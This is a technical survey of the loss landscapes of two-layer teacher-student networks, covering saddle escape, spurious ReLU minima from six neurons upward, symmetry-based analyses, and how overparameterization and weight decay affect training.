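### How the proof works

The proof first reduces the problem to three dimensions. In the equation ∂L/∂w₁ = 0, the terms with v₁ and v₂ lie in the teacher plane, so only the student vectors contribute to the part perpendicular to that plane. The students' perpendicular parts must therefore be parallel, so all four weight vectors lie in a three-dimensional space.

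The second step shows that if a student leaves the teacher plane, neither student has a component along v_Δ. Define the teacher force on student i as

T_i = (π − θ_i1)v₁ + (π − θ_i2)v₂.

At a stationary point outside the plane, T₁ and T₂ point in the same direction, which is a combination of ŵ₁ and ŵ₂ with positive coefficients. Suppose that both students lean towards v₁. Then, after projection onto the teacher plane, the force points in a direction between the two students. But Li and colleagues prove that the force on a student points closer to the bisector than the student does, and a direction between the two students cannot be closer to the bisector than both of them. So neither student leans to either side.

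Only two-dimensional problems remain. Outside the teacher plane, a trigonometric inequality shows that the students must be mirror images, and the angle between each student and the bisector then satisfies an equation with exactly one root. Inside the plane, students pointing in the same or opposite directions give the three families on the bisector line. Any other stationary pair has one student on each side of the bisector. Li and colleagues divide these pairs into four cases by where the students lie relative to v₁, v₂, −v₁ and −v₂, and find that only the teacher satisfies the equations.

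The result does not hold for wider networks. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found bad local minima when the student and teacher had the same number of neurons, from 6 to 20.

### Zero weights and wide angles

The classification excludes students with a zero weight vector, but these points cannot be bad local minima either. Suppose w₁ = 0 and w₂ has the best length for its direction, which implies E[(y − f(x))f(x)] = 0. Then

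E[(y − f(x))y] = E[(y − f(x))²] = 2L,

which is positive because one neuron cannot copy two with different directions. Since y is the sum of the two teacher neurons' outputs, the error y − f(x) correlates positively with at least one of them. If w₁ grows in that neuron's direction, the loss falls at once. If w₂ does not have the best length, changing its length lowers the loss.

The main theorem covers angles up to 90 degrees, but in an appendix Li and colleagues extend the classification to about 127.5 degrees, where tan(α/2) = π − α/2. Beyond that angle, the curvature for moving two merged students sideways together, which is 1 − μ at r = r₊/2, becomes negative, and new stationary points appear with both students merged along a direction off the bisector. At α = 150 degrees, for example, this direction is about 67 degrees from the bisector and 8 degrees from one of the teacher's vectors.

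These new points are also strict saddles, since the argument about separating merged students does not depend on the angle. Whether the list is complete above 127.5 degrees is still open, so a bad local minimum could exist there. The numerical maps in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* show only global minima when the teacher's output weights share a sign, which suggests that there are no bad ones.

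### From a small start to the saddle

Training from small random weights passes close to the saddle with both students at (r₊/2)v̄. While the students are short, they hardly affect each other, and each one lowers the loss fastest by pointing where q(θ_i1) + q(θ_i2) is largest. When the teacher vectors are 90 degrees apart, this sum is 0.755 on the bisector and 0.659 on a teacher vector, so each student turns towards the bisector. Under gradient flow, a student turns at a speed inversely proportional to its length, so it finishes turning before its length has changed much. Li and colleagues prove that with more than two teacher neurons, a short student's best direction is still the teacher's mean direction if all pairs of teacher vectors form the same angle of at most 90 degrees.

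Next, the students grow. On the bisector their lengths follow

d|w_i|/dt = ½(r₊ − |w₁| − |w₂|).

The sum of the lengths approaches r₊, with the gap shrinking as e^(−t), and the difference between the lengths stays constant. Students that start short therefore end up with almost equal lengths, near the middle of the segment of saddles. For sufficiently small Gaussian initial weights, the students come within any chosen distance of the saddle at the middle in bounded time, except with probability exponentially small in d.

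Even students that start in the right directions make this detour. In Tian's simulation with orthogonal teachers, students that started at 0.001v₁ and 0.001v₂ each first gained a component along the other teacher vector and later lost it. For orthonormal teachers of any width, Tian proved that gradient flow reaches the teacher if student j starts at xv_j plus y times the sum of the other teacher vectors, with 0 ≤ y < x ≤ 1. If x = y, the students stay identical and converge to the saddle.

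### Leaving the saddle

The Hessian at the saddle with both students at (r₊/2)v̄ has six kinds of eigenvector. Here μ is evaluated at r = r₊/2 and equals 0.596 at 90 degrees.

| Movement of the students | Eigenvalue | At 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| together along v̄ | 1 | 1 |
| together along v_Δ | 1 − μ | 0.40 |
| together, perpendicular to the teacher plane | 1 − μ/2 | 0.70 |
| apart along v̄ | 0 | 0 |
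| apart along v_Δ | −μ | −0.60 |
| apart, perpendicular to the teacher plane | −μ/2 | −0.30 |

The zero eigenvalue corresponds to moving along the segment of saddles. Separating the students along v_Δ is the most unstable direction because it increases their combined output on inputs with large |v_Δ·x|, where the merged students' output is furthest below the teacher's.

At α = 90 degrees, separation along v_Δ grows by a factor of e every 1.7 time units, compared with every 15 time units on the plateau of two erf students. Escape is much slower when the angle is narrow. At α = 10 degrees, the same growth takes about 18 time units, but the loss at the saddle is then only 0.00014.

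For α ≤ 90 degrees, Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges to one of the two global minima, (v₁, v₂) or (v₂, v₁), from almost every start, large or small. Handling the strict saddles is easier than showing that a student almost never shrinks to zero, where the gradient is undefined. The proof describes the shrinking student by its length and direction and rescales time so that it takes infinitely long to reach zero. Near almost all possible end points, the rescaled flow expands volume, so the set of starts that stay there forever has zero volume. A separate argument covers the two end points where one student equals a teacher vector and the other student reaches zero from the direction opposite to the other teacher vector.

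This theorem gives no convergence time. For the time to leave the bisector, Li and colleagues prove an estimate that depends on the average initial length R of the students and the initial distance a between them along v_Δ:

T ≈ (1/μ) log(R^μ/a),

with an error that stays bounded as d grows. The formula follows from the separation rate. While the students have a common length r, the distance between them along v_Δ grows at rate 2 sin(α/2)/(πr), which is large when they are short. Growth in length from R to r₊/2 therefore multiplies this distance by about R^(−μ), and afterwards it grows as e^(μt). The students still look merged during the first part, because their lengths grow even faster than the distance between them.

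For Gaussian initial weights with standard deviation s, R is about s√d and a is about s, which gives

T ≈ (1/μ − 1) log(1/s) + ½ log d.

At 90 degrees with d = 100 and s = 10⁻⁴, this is about 8.5 time units, up to the bounded error. Multiplying d by 10 adds only 1.15 time units.

The estimate holds under several conditions:

- The students start with comparable lengths, and a is at least a constant times R/√d.
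- Both students start on the side of v̄, meaning w_i·v̄ > 0, and on opposite sides along v_Δ. A Gaussian start meets these sign conditions with probability one in eight.
- R√d is small, even after multiplication by a factor logarithmic in d and 1/R. For Gaussian weights, this requires s to be somewhat smaller than 1/d.

The last condition limits how far the students separate outside the teacher plane. This separation grows at half the rate of the separation along v_Δ, but it starts about √d times larger because it is spread over d − 2 directions. By the time the students have separated along v_Δ, their separation outside the plane is about √(R√d), which is small only if R√d is small.

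Simulations suggest that the logarithmic growth does not depend on these conditions. Li and colleagues measured escape times from random starts at s = 10⁻⁴ for several teacher angles. The times grew with log d at fitted slopes of 0.48 to 0.55, close to the predicted ½. The time from the escape to the global minimum hardly changed with d. No proof yet covers random starts with high probability.

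## ReLU networks of equal width with six or more neurons

In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir proved that when the student and teacher both have m neurons, the loss has a bad local minimum for every m from 6 to 20, even when the teacher's vectors are orthonormal. The loss has no bad local minima when both networks have two neurons.

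### A proof that starts from a failed training run

The loss and its gradient have closed forms, but nobody had a formula for the points where the gradient vanishes. Safran and Shamir therefore ran gradient descent on the exact population loss until it stopped at a point with positive loss. A numerical run only brings the gradient close to zero, so they then proved that a true local minimum lies next to this point.

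The proof needs an upper bound ε on the length of the gradient at the candidate point, a lower bound λ on the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian there, and an upper bound B on the third derivative in any direction nearby. By Taylor's theorem, moving a distance t in any direction gives

loss(t) ≥ loss(0) − εt + ½λt² − (B/6)t³.

For six neurons λ is 0.0047. The formula for B in the paper gives about 59 at these weights, and the published radius implies that ε is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The terms after loss(0) add up to a positive number for every t between roughly 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. So the loss everywhere on some tiny sphere around the candidate is higher than at the centre. The loss is continuous, so it has a lowest point in the closed ball bounded by that sphere. That point cannot lie on the sphere, so it is a local minimum.

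To show that this minimum is not global, Safran and Shamir bound how much the loss can vary inside the ball. With six neurons, the loss varies by less than 10⁻¹², while its value at the candidate is 0.025.

Rounding errors could invalidate all of these numbers, so the final checks use arithmetic with guaranteed precision. The smallest eigenvalue was the hardest to certify. Safran and Shamir computed an approximate eigendecomposition in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, then rigorously bounded how far the resulting matrix can be from the true Hessian. By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue can be off by more than that distance. They also checked that no neuron in the ball is zero and that no two neurons coincide, since the loss is not smooth at such points. Checking one candidate took anywhere from less than a minute to a few hours.

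### From orthonormal teachers to nearly all teachers

The theorem first covers the case d = m. For larger d, one can pad the weight vectors of the bad minimum with zeros. The gradient stays the same, and each additional input coordinate adds the same m by m block to the Hessian, so checking one extra coordinate is enough for every larger d.

The second extension is to teachers whose vectors are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. In a high dimension d, these vectors are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length, so after a rotation and a rescaling the loss is a slightly perturbed version of the orthonormal one. If the perturbation is small enough, the loss at the centre of the ball is still lower than on the surrounding sphere, so the ball still contains a bad minimum. This happens with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω(d)).

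The argument gives no useful value for d. With six neurons, the guaranteed margin between centre and sphere is only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and the perturbation has to be smaller than that. The true barrier around the minimum is probably much higher, because B is a worst-case bound.

### How often gradient descent gets stuck

Training may never reach a bad minimum even if one exists. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of widths up to 20, with d = m*, step size 0.1 and Gaussian initial weights of variance 1/d. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended at a certified bad minimum.

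| Teacher width m* | m = m* | m = m* + 1 | m = m* + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 12.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 34.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 12 | 58.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 14 | 73.6 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 16 | 85.1 | 18.0 | 0 |
| 18 | 90.0 | 36.9 | 0 |
| 19 | 93.4 | 49.1 | not run |
| 20 | 94.0 | not run | not run |

Every run with fewer than six neurons reached the global minimum. When student and teacher have equal width, the failure rate rises with width from almost zero to 94%. When the student has one extra neuron, the failure rate still rises, but only at larger widths, and the computer-assisted proof also establishes bad minima for m* = 8 and every m* from 10 to 19. No run with two or more extra neurons got stuck. Safran and Shamir conjectured that a sufficiently overparameterised student might have no bad minima, but noted that networks larger than theirs could behave differently.

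These minima are bad in the sense that their loss is above the global minimum, but they are fairly good in practice. For m = 6, the loss at the bad minimum is 0.025, compared with 0.27 for the best linear function and 1.02 for the best constant prediction, so a student stuck there has learned most of the teacher's nonlinear behaviour.

### One neuron pointing the wrong way

At six neurons, three of the 1,000 runs failed, and all three ended at the same point up to the order of the neurons. With the teacher vectors numbered so that v₆ is the odd one out, the weights are

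w_j = 0.987v_j + 0.308v₆ − 0.050 (sum of the other four), for j = 1, …, 5,

w₆ = −0.602v₆ + 0.225 (v₁ + … + v₅).

Five students nearly copy one teacher neuron each. The sixth points about 140 degrees away from v₆, the only teacher vector left for it.

This arrangement nearly matches the teacher because max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2. Since |z| does not change when z changes sign, a neuron along −v₆ has the correct absolute-value part and the wrong linear part. The other five students compensate for the linear part by tilting towards v₆. The six student vectors add up to 0.94 along v₆ and 1.01 along each other teacher vector, close to the teacher's sum. To reach the global minimum, the sixth student would have to reverse direction while the other five tilt back, and any small step in that direction raises the loss.

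### What the minimum keeps of the teacher's symmetry

The regular pattern in these numbers led Yossi Arjevani and Michael Field to study the problem through its symmetries. If the teacher's vectors are the coordinate axes, reordering the student neurons or the input coordinates does not change the loss. At the global minimum w_j = v_j, applying the same reordering to both neurons and coordinates leaves the weights unchanged, for any of the m! reorderings. At the bad minimum with six neurons, this is true for the 120 of 720 reorderings that keep the sixth neuron in place.

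Arjevani and Field (2019), in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, propose that this is typical, in that the bad minima that stochastic gradient descent finds lose as little of the teacher's symmetry as possible. In 100 runs with 20 neurons, every end point had such a block pattern. When they doubled the length of half the teacher's vectors, the end points lost the corresponding symmetry. The same patterns appeared with inputs uniform between −1 and 1 instead of Gaussian, and with leaky ReLU or ordinary softplus instead of ReLU. They did not check that these end points are minima, but the softplus runs suggest that softplus students may get stuck even when the teacher's vectors have length one, a case that the limiting argument for steep softplus does not cover.

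The principle has exceptions. The end points of training lose their symmetry as the inputs shift from the interval [−1, 1] to [0, 2], and in networks with four to six layers only the lowest layers show symmetry. Arjevani and Field have not proved that bad minima must be symmetric.

When a weight matrix has the symmetry of the six-neuron example, it depends on only five numbers, whatever the width m. Three describe the aligned neurons and two describe the one that points the wrong way. The gradient at such a matrix has the same symmetry, so finding a stationary point means solving five equations in five unknowns, with m as a parameter. Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Symmetry & critical points for a model shallow neural network*, solve them by a power series in 1/√m, starting from the limit of infinite width, where the five numbers are 1, 0, 0, 0 and −1.

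### The loss of each family

For large m the leading terms of the solution are

w_j ≈ v_j + (2/m)v_m for j < m, and w_m ≈ −v_m + (4/(πm))(v₁ + … + v_{m−1}).

Its loss is (½ − 2/π²)/m, or about 0.297/m. Most of this comes from variation in the number of active neurons. Reversing the last neuron changes the output by −v_m·x. Each other neuron adds (2/m)v_m·x when it is active. About half of them are active, so on average these additions cancel the change. But the number of active neurons typically differs from m/2 by about √m/2, which leaves an error of about v_m·x/√m and a loss of 1/(2m). The remaining small components of the weights reduce this to 0.297/m.

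Other families reverse more neurons. *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2021) derives the following ones for d = m ≥ 9. The last column gives the number of minima in each family, treating minima that differ only in the order of the student's neurons as the same.

| Reversed neurons | Loss for large m | Loss at m = 100 | Number of minima |
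|---|---|---|---|
| none (global minimum) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.297/m | 0.003 | m |
| 2 | 0.595/m | 0.006 | m(m − 1)/2 |
| 3 | 0.892/m | 0.009 | m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 |
| all but 2 | tends to 0.182 | 0.14 | m(m − 1)/2 |
| all but 1 | tends to 0.182 | 0.14 | m |
| all | tends to 0.182 | 0.14 | 1 |

Each reversed neuron raises the loss by the same amount as long as there are few of them. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* later used the number of reversed neurons to classify the minima in high dimension. These points remain minima when the output weights are also trained, but they are no longer isolated, because a ReLU neuron's input and output weights can be rescaled without changing the function it computes.

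The counts partly explain the failure rates. With 20 neurons there is one global minimum up to reordering, but there are 20 minima with one reversed neuron, 190 with two and 1,140 with three. The average loss at the bad minima that Safran and Shamir found fell from 0.025 at six neurons to 0.020 at nine, then rose to 0.033 at twenty. At twenty neurons, the leading terms give a loss of 0.015 for one reversed neuron and 0.030 for two, so a typical failed run probably ended with two or more. The counts are not a full explanation, because there are as many minima with all but one neuron reversed as with exactly one reversed, yet those with all but one reversed have high loss and never appeared in Safran and Shamir's runs. Arjevani and Field have no explanation for why random initial weights favour the families whose loss shrinks with width.

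The symmetry method also removes the limit of 20 neurons. The computer-assisted proof handles one width at a time, whereas Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, show that bad minima exist for arbitrarily large m, with d ≥ m. They prove that the series used in their analysis converge for sufficiently large widths, and suspect that these series converge at every width of interest.

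### Why the trouble starts at six

Since m enters the five equations only as a parameter, it need not be a whole number. Arjevani and Field follow the family with one reversed neuron as m varies continuously (with d = m) and track the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The stationary point is a saddle at m = 3. The lowest eigenvalue reaches zero at m ≈ 5.71, and for larger m the point is a minimum. The next whole number is six, the smallest width at which Safran and Shamir found a failure.

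Their runs fit this account. At m = 6 the point has only just become a minimum, with a lowest curvature of 0.0047, and three runs in 1,000 reach it. At m = 8 the bad minima have an average lowest curvature of 0.021, and 126 runs in 1,000 get stuck. Minima with two reversed neurons first appear at nine neurons, where the average loss of the failed runs also stops falling.

The six-neuron threshold applies to only one family of minima, so it does not prove that orthonormal teachers with three, four or five neurons have no bad minima. The evidence that they have none is that gradient descent never got stuck, since no classification like the one for two neurons exists for these widths. Teachers that are not orthogonal can have bad minima at smaller widths, as with the three-neuron teacher in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*.

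In preliminary experiments, Arjevani and Field increased the number of student neurons while keeping d fixed. The bad minima turned back into saddles, and their loss seemed unchanged. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) examines how the added neurons create directions of descent.

### Curvature does not reveal a bad minimum

According to a long-standing hypothesis, flat minima, where the loss rises slowly in most directions, tend to give networks that predict new data well. If so, the Hessian might help tell good minima from bad ones. In the matched ReLU model, Arjevani and Field can compare the Hessians at good and bad minima exactly.

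With the output weights fixed at one and d = m, the Hessian has m² eigenvalues. At the global minimum, m(m − 1)/2 of them equal ¼ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091 and m(m − 3)/2 equal ¼ + 1/(2π) ≈ 0.409. For m = 20, these two values account for 360 of the 400 eigenvalues. Most of the others are either near ¼ or grow in proportion to m. At the minimum with one reversed neuron and m = 20, 153 eigenvalues are near 0.075 and 152 are near 0.393. In general, the eigenvalues at the global and bad minima differ by amounts that shrink at least as fast as 1/√m, apart from a number of exceptions proportional to m. When all neurons are reversed, the exceptions also agree to this accuracy.

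The Gaussian distribution accounts for much of this. The part of the Hessian that does not contain the error is built from averages of σ′(w_i·x)σ′(w_j·x)xxᵀ. Reversing every weight vector is equivalent to replacing x by −x, which leaves these averages unchanged because the Gaussian distribution is symmetric. Reversing a single neuron's weight vector affects only the blocks that involve that neuron.

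So in wide networks a minimum with a loss of 0.18 and one with a loss of zero can have practically the same curvatures, and no measure of flatness based only on the Hessian's eigenvalues can reliably distinguish them. Curvature also cannot explain which minima training finds, since runs often end with a few neurons reversed but rarely with all of them. Other measures, such as the volume of the region from which gradient descent reaches a minimum, might do better. The hypothesis also concerns networks trained on a finite sample, whereas this comparison uses the population loss.

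At moderate widths, the Hessians at the global minimum and the bad local minima differ. The smallest eigenvalue at the global minimum is 0.091 at every width. At the bad minima that Safran and Shamir found, it averaged 0.005 for six neurons, 0.030 for ten and 0.038 for twenty. The bad minima are therefore flatter in their flattest direction, so choosing the flatter minimum by this measure would favour them over the global one.

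Trained networks outside this model also commonly have Hessian eigenvalues that form a few clusters, with some large outliers. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) extends the symmetry explanation to three-layer ReLU networks, including ones trained to classify mixtures of Gaussians. The eigenvalues of these networks cluster because the trained network is close to a more symmetric configuration in which many eigenvalues are exactly equal.

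## ReLU students wider than the teacher

As before, the teacher's vectors are orthonormal, the inputs are Gaussian and the output weights are one. A matched ReLU student with six or more neurons can get stuck with one or more neurons pointing against the teacher vectors they should match. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, one extra student neuron made such failures much rarer, and no run with two extra neurons got stuck. Extra neurons turn the old minima into saddles, but new minima can form in the wider network.

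### A spare neuron at zero

The simplest way to widen a stuck student is to add a neuron with zero weights. As in the two-neuron problem, the loss then falls immediately if the new neuron grows in the direction of a suitable teacher neuron. With m* teacher neurons and loss L, the initial rate is at least 2L/m* per unit of length, or at least 0.008 for the bad minimum with six neurons and loss 0.025.

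So a bad minimum is no longer a minimum once a neuron is added at zero. But random initial weights are never exactly zero, and a spare neuron that has already grown may not allow the same escape.

### Splitting a neuron

A more general way to widen the student is to replace a neuron w_i by two neurons αw_i and (1 − α)w_i, with α between 0 and 1. Their outputs add up to the original neuron's output on every input, so the loss stays the same. The gradient for a ReLU neuron depends on its direction but not its length, so both new neurons have zero gradient. Each bad minimum of the matched student therefore becomes a segment of stationary points in the wider student.

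Now move the two parts apart, one by u and the other by −u. As with the merged pair in the two-neuron problem, this raises the student's output only on inputs near the boundary w_i·x = 0, so the loss falls if the output there is too low on average. To second order the change in loss is

uᵀB_iu / (2α(1 − α)),

where B_i is the part of neuron i's Hessian block that contains the error. For a ReLU, it averages the error times xxᵀ over inputs on the boundary. If B_i has a negative eigenvalue, the split point is a strict saddle for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

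The closed form of B_i shows what decides the sign. Every other student neuron contributes a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and every teacher neuron subtracts one. With θ_ij for the angle between students i and j, and φ_ir for the angle between student i and teacher r, the trace is

tr B_i = (d / 2π|w_i|) × (Σ_{j≠i} |w_j| sin θ_ij − Σ_r sin φ_ir).

For the reversed neuron in the six-neuron minimum, the student sum is 5.19 and the teacher sum is 5.43, so the trace is negative. The lowest eigenvalue is about −0.09, along u = 0.64v₆ + 0.34(v₁ + … + v₅). Splitting the neuron in half and moving each half a distance s in opposite directions along u lowers the loss, initially 0.025, by about 0.18s². One half turns towards v₆, the teacher vector that no student matches, and the other turns away from it.

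In *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) prove that such a neuron exists if the student before the split is no wider than the teacher and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most m*. In the six-neuron example they add up to 5.98, just under the limit.

They have not proved that every bad minimum meets the length condition, and their general bound on the sum is only mm*, but their experiments support the claim. For each width from 6 to 100, they ran gradient descent 500 times from ordinary random weights and 100 times from very large ones. Every bad minimum they found met the condition, usually by a small margin, and every neuron in it had a B_i with a negative eigenvalue. At those minima, splitting any neuron gives a saddle.

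Splitting a neuron at a global minimum has no such effect. The error is zero there, so every B_i is zero, and the split network is another global minimum.

### Slower progress near the global minimum

Extra neurons make the loss landscape worse near the teacher. When the student and teacher have the same width, the loss curves upward in every direction at a global minimum, with curvature of at least 0.091. Safran and colleagues prove that with even one extra neuron, every neighbourhood of a global minimum with no zero neurons contains points where the loss curves downward in some direction.

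The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which would guarantee exponentially fast convergence, also fails. It requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least a positive constant times the loss. When a pair of students learns a single teacher neuron, their loss is proportional to s³ and the length of their gradient to s², where s measures how far apart they are. The squared gradient length divided by the loss is therefore proportional to s, so it goes to zero as the students come together.

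The bad directions are rare, occurring only when several students share a teacher vector and their displacements from it nearly cancel. Safran and colleagues prove that gradient descent with added noise converges for functions with this property, but that the ReLU loss has it exactly, without a small error term, is still a conjecture. So a wider student has the advantage of avoiding bad minima, but it converges more slowly at the end.

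### Minima that need two extra neurons

The splitting theorem concerns only points that come from the narrower network. In *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Arjevani and Field look for stationary points of the wider network that have the same symmetry as the old minima but are not split copies of them. They take d = m* and classify these points for large m*.

| Reversed neurons in the matched student | m = m* | m = m* + 1 | m = m* + 2 |
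|---|---|---|---|
| all | minimum | strict saddle | no such family |
| one | minimum | minimum | strict saddle |
| all but one | minimum | minimum | strict saddle |

The most symmetric minimum, with all neurons reversed, is the first to disappear as the student gets wider. One extra neuron gives it m* − 1 directions of descent, but the curvature along them is only about −0.0075 for large m*. The families with one exceptional neuron disappear only with two extra neurons. Minima with two or more reversed neurons are even less symmetric, and Arjevani and Field expect that some of them may remain minima even with two extra neurons.

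The family with one reversed neuron exists from m* = 6 at matched width and from m* = 8 with one extra neuron. This agrees with the runs of Safran and Shamir, which first got stuck at those two widths. Its loss for large m* falls only from 0.297/m* to 0.267/m* with the first extra neuron, and the second hardly changes it. (The decimals printed in the paper are ten times larger than its own closed form.)

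A leading-order calculation reproduces the value 0.267 and locates the extra neuron. This neuron is short, with length about 1.7/√m*, and lies in the plane spanned by the unmatched teacher vector and the sum of the other teacher vectors, about 33 degrees from the line through the unmatched vector. It slightly reduces the error left by the other neurons but doesn't replace the missing one.

One extra neuron already makes the minimum fragile, lowering its smallest curvature from 0.091 to about 0.004. The smallest curvature in the directions that later become unstable is 0.023. As a minimum of this kind nears the point where it becomes a saddle, many saddles converge on it. This rapidly shrinks its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which gradient descent reaches it. That would explain why training can avoid a minimum that still exists. The classification also holds for teachers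 close enough to orthonormal.

### Overlap matrices as variables

The symmetry analysis finds minima but doesn't tell how often training reaches them. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli address this in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* with the closed equations for inner products that physicists developed for soft committee machines. The equations track two matrices:

Q_ij = w_i·w_j and R_ir = w_i·v_r.

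Q holds the overlaps among student neurons, and R holds the overlaps between student and teacher neurons. When the student and the teacher have 17 neurons each, Q and R together have 442 distinct entries, whatever the input dimension.

Simulated runs end at a few sharply separated loss levels. After a suitable reordering of the students, R has negative diagonal entries for some students, which the paper calls anti-aligned, and positive ones for the rest. Within each group, all diagonal entries are equal and so are all off-diagonal ones. With this block pattern, 11 numbers describe Q and R at matched width, and 16 with one extra neuron. Setting the derivatives of these numbers to zero gives equations that Newton's method solves, starting from the simulated end points. The resulting losses match the simulated levels.

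Huang (2026), in the master's thesis *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studies the same model. With 17 students and 17 teachers, the loss levels are about 0.013, 0.024, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.054 for one to five anti-aligned students. Each additional anti-aligned student raises the loss slightly less than the one before.

As in the six-neuron example, these minima depend on the aligned students, which tilt and change length to correct the error that reversed neurons cause in the linear part.

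Variations of the model support this account:

- Leaky ReLU students have the same reversed neurons. Erf students showed none in a few runs with 12 neurons, which makes sense because reversing an erf neuron changes the sign of its whole output and leaves no correct part.
- If the students must stay orthonormal, the aligned ones cannot compensate, and the separate loss levels disappear. Training does not improve, however. With 17 students the final losses lie between 0.18 and 0.30, far above those of the usual bad minima.
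- If every student must keep length one, surplus neurons cannot shrink or share a teacher vector. With 19 students and 17 teachers, the lowest loss found was about 0.355.

### Ten thousand runs with 17 teacher neurons

The paper then follows 10,000 random starts for each of three student widths. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with each number of anti-aligned students.

| Anti-aligned students | 17 students | 18 students | 19 students |
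|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09 | 59.29 | 99.63 |
| 1 | 27.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 29.05 | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 18.94 | 10.83 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 7.55 | 8.99 | 0.00 |
| not listed in the paper | 3.85 | 18.79 | 0.01 |

With one extra neuron, the family of bad minima with a single anti-aligned student neuron disappears, but the families with two or more remain. With two extra neurons, about one run in 280 still ends in a bad minimum. Safran and Shamir saw no failures with two extra neurons, but they made only 1,000 runs per width, so they could easily have missed a rate this low at the smaller widths they tried.

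A second table in the same paper compares training methods and gives lower success rates for gradient descent with 19 students.

| Students | First table | Second table, gradient descent | Second table, output weights also trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13.09 | 13.25 | 13.24 |
| 18 | 59.29 | 64.18 | 67.91 |
| 19 | 99.63 | 77.50 | 99.48 |

Chance cannot explain a gap of 22 percentage points in 10,000 runs, and the paper gives no reason for it. Slow convergence is a likely cause. The first table sorts runs by the pattern of their overlaps, so it can count a run as successful before its loss is very small. The second may apply a loss threshold at a fixed stopping time, which would exclude runs that are still converging. The two tables agree at matched width, where convergence near the teacher is exponentially fast, and differ most at 19 student neurons, where the surplus neurons slow convergence.

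Such choices also matter in Huang's thesis, which counts a run as global if its loss is below 10⁻³, as a bad minimum if the loss is higher but the overlaps have nearly stopped changing, and otherwise as neither. For 18 students this gives 57.50% global, 36.88% bad minima and 5.62% neither. The thesis does not contain the 77.50% figure. If slow convergence is the cause, 99.63% is the better estimate of how often training avoids the bad families, and 77.50% is how often it finished in the time allowed.

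### Did the one-neuron family really vanish?

The table seems to contradict Arjevani and Field, who prove that, when m* is large, the minimum with one reversed neuron remains a minimum after one neuron is added to the student. Judging by the loss levels, the two papers may use different labels for the same minimum.

At matched width, minima with one and two anti-aligned students have losses of 0.0125 and 0.0240. With 18 students, minima with two anti-aligned students have a loss of 0.0117. This is 6% below the matched-width loss for one anti-aligned student, close to the 10% drop that Arjevani and Field calculate for large networks. Minima with two anti-aligned students are not equivalent at the two widths; if they were, the extra student would have halved the loss.

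The labels would differ if the short extra neuron also points away from the unmatched teacher vector, because the student would then have two anti-aligned neurons but only one unmatched teacher neuron. This is possible because, to leading order, the extra neuron lowers the loss equally whichever way it points along its line. However, the block pattern that Huang and colleagues fit to this family pairs the two anti-aligned student neurons with different teacher neurons, which is evidence against it. Neither paper compares its minima with the other's. Solving the 7 equations of Arjevani and Field at m* = 17 would settle the question.

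In both accounts, the surviving minima are hard to reach. Huang explored the loss around them with the string method, which places a chain of points between two minima and lets the points slide downhill to find a low path. When the student was as wide as the teacher, paths between two copies of the same minimum with reordered neurons crossed clear barriers. With one extra neuron, the chain between several pairs of bad minima slid into the basin of the global minimum, leaving only tiny bumps in the loss near the endpoints. The thesis treats these results as exploratory because the method is numerically sensitive.

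### Infinitely many neurons

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models using Optimal Transport*, study the infinite-width limit. They describe a student by the distribution of its neurons instead of a list of weight vectors. The student's output is linear in this distribution, so the squared loss is convex in it.

They prove that, under technical conditions, if the initial neurons cover every direction and gradient flow converges, it converges to a global minimum. The argument resembles the one for a neuron at zero. Whenever the student is not optimal, adding neurons in some direction would lower the loss. An infinitely wide student already has neurons in that direction, and they can grow.

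The theorem assumes convergence and gives no sufficient finite width. The simulations with 17 teacher neurons suggest that two extra neurons are nearly enough when the teacher is orthonormal. For some other teachers, a bad minimum persists at every finite width.

### Weight decay on finite data

A finite sample with weight decay can require far more neurons. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, study ReLU students with trainable output weights and the loss

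(1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² + λ × (sum of all squared weights).

They divide the weight space into regions. Within each region, the sign of each output weight and the set of training inputs that activate each neuron are fixed. They prove that if the width is at least of order min(n^d, 2^n), up to a logarithmic factor, almost all regions contain a global minimum and no bad local minimum. An earlier result for training without weight decay needs a width of only about n/d to make regions with bad stationary points rare.

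For 100 inputs in 10 dimensions, n/d is 10, but a single neuron has about 8 trillion possible combinations of activation pattern and output sign. The width has to be comparable to that number because weight decay leaves only the perfect fits with nearly the smallest weights as global minima, whereas every perfect fit would be one without it. Some global minimum uses at most n + 1 neurons, and a region contains a global minimum if its neurons include the same patterns as that one. When patterns are random, the student needs enough neurons for all of those patterns to appear.

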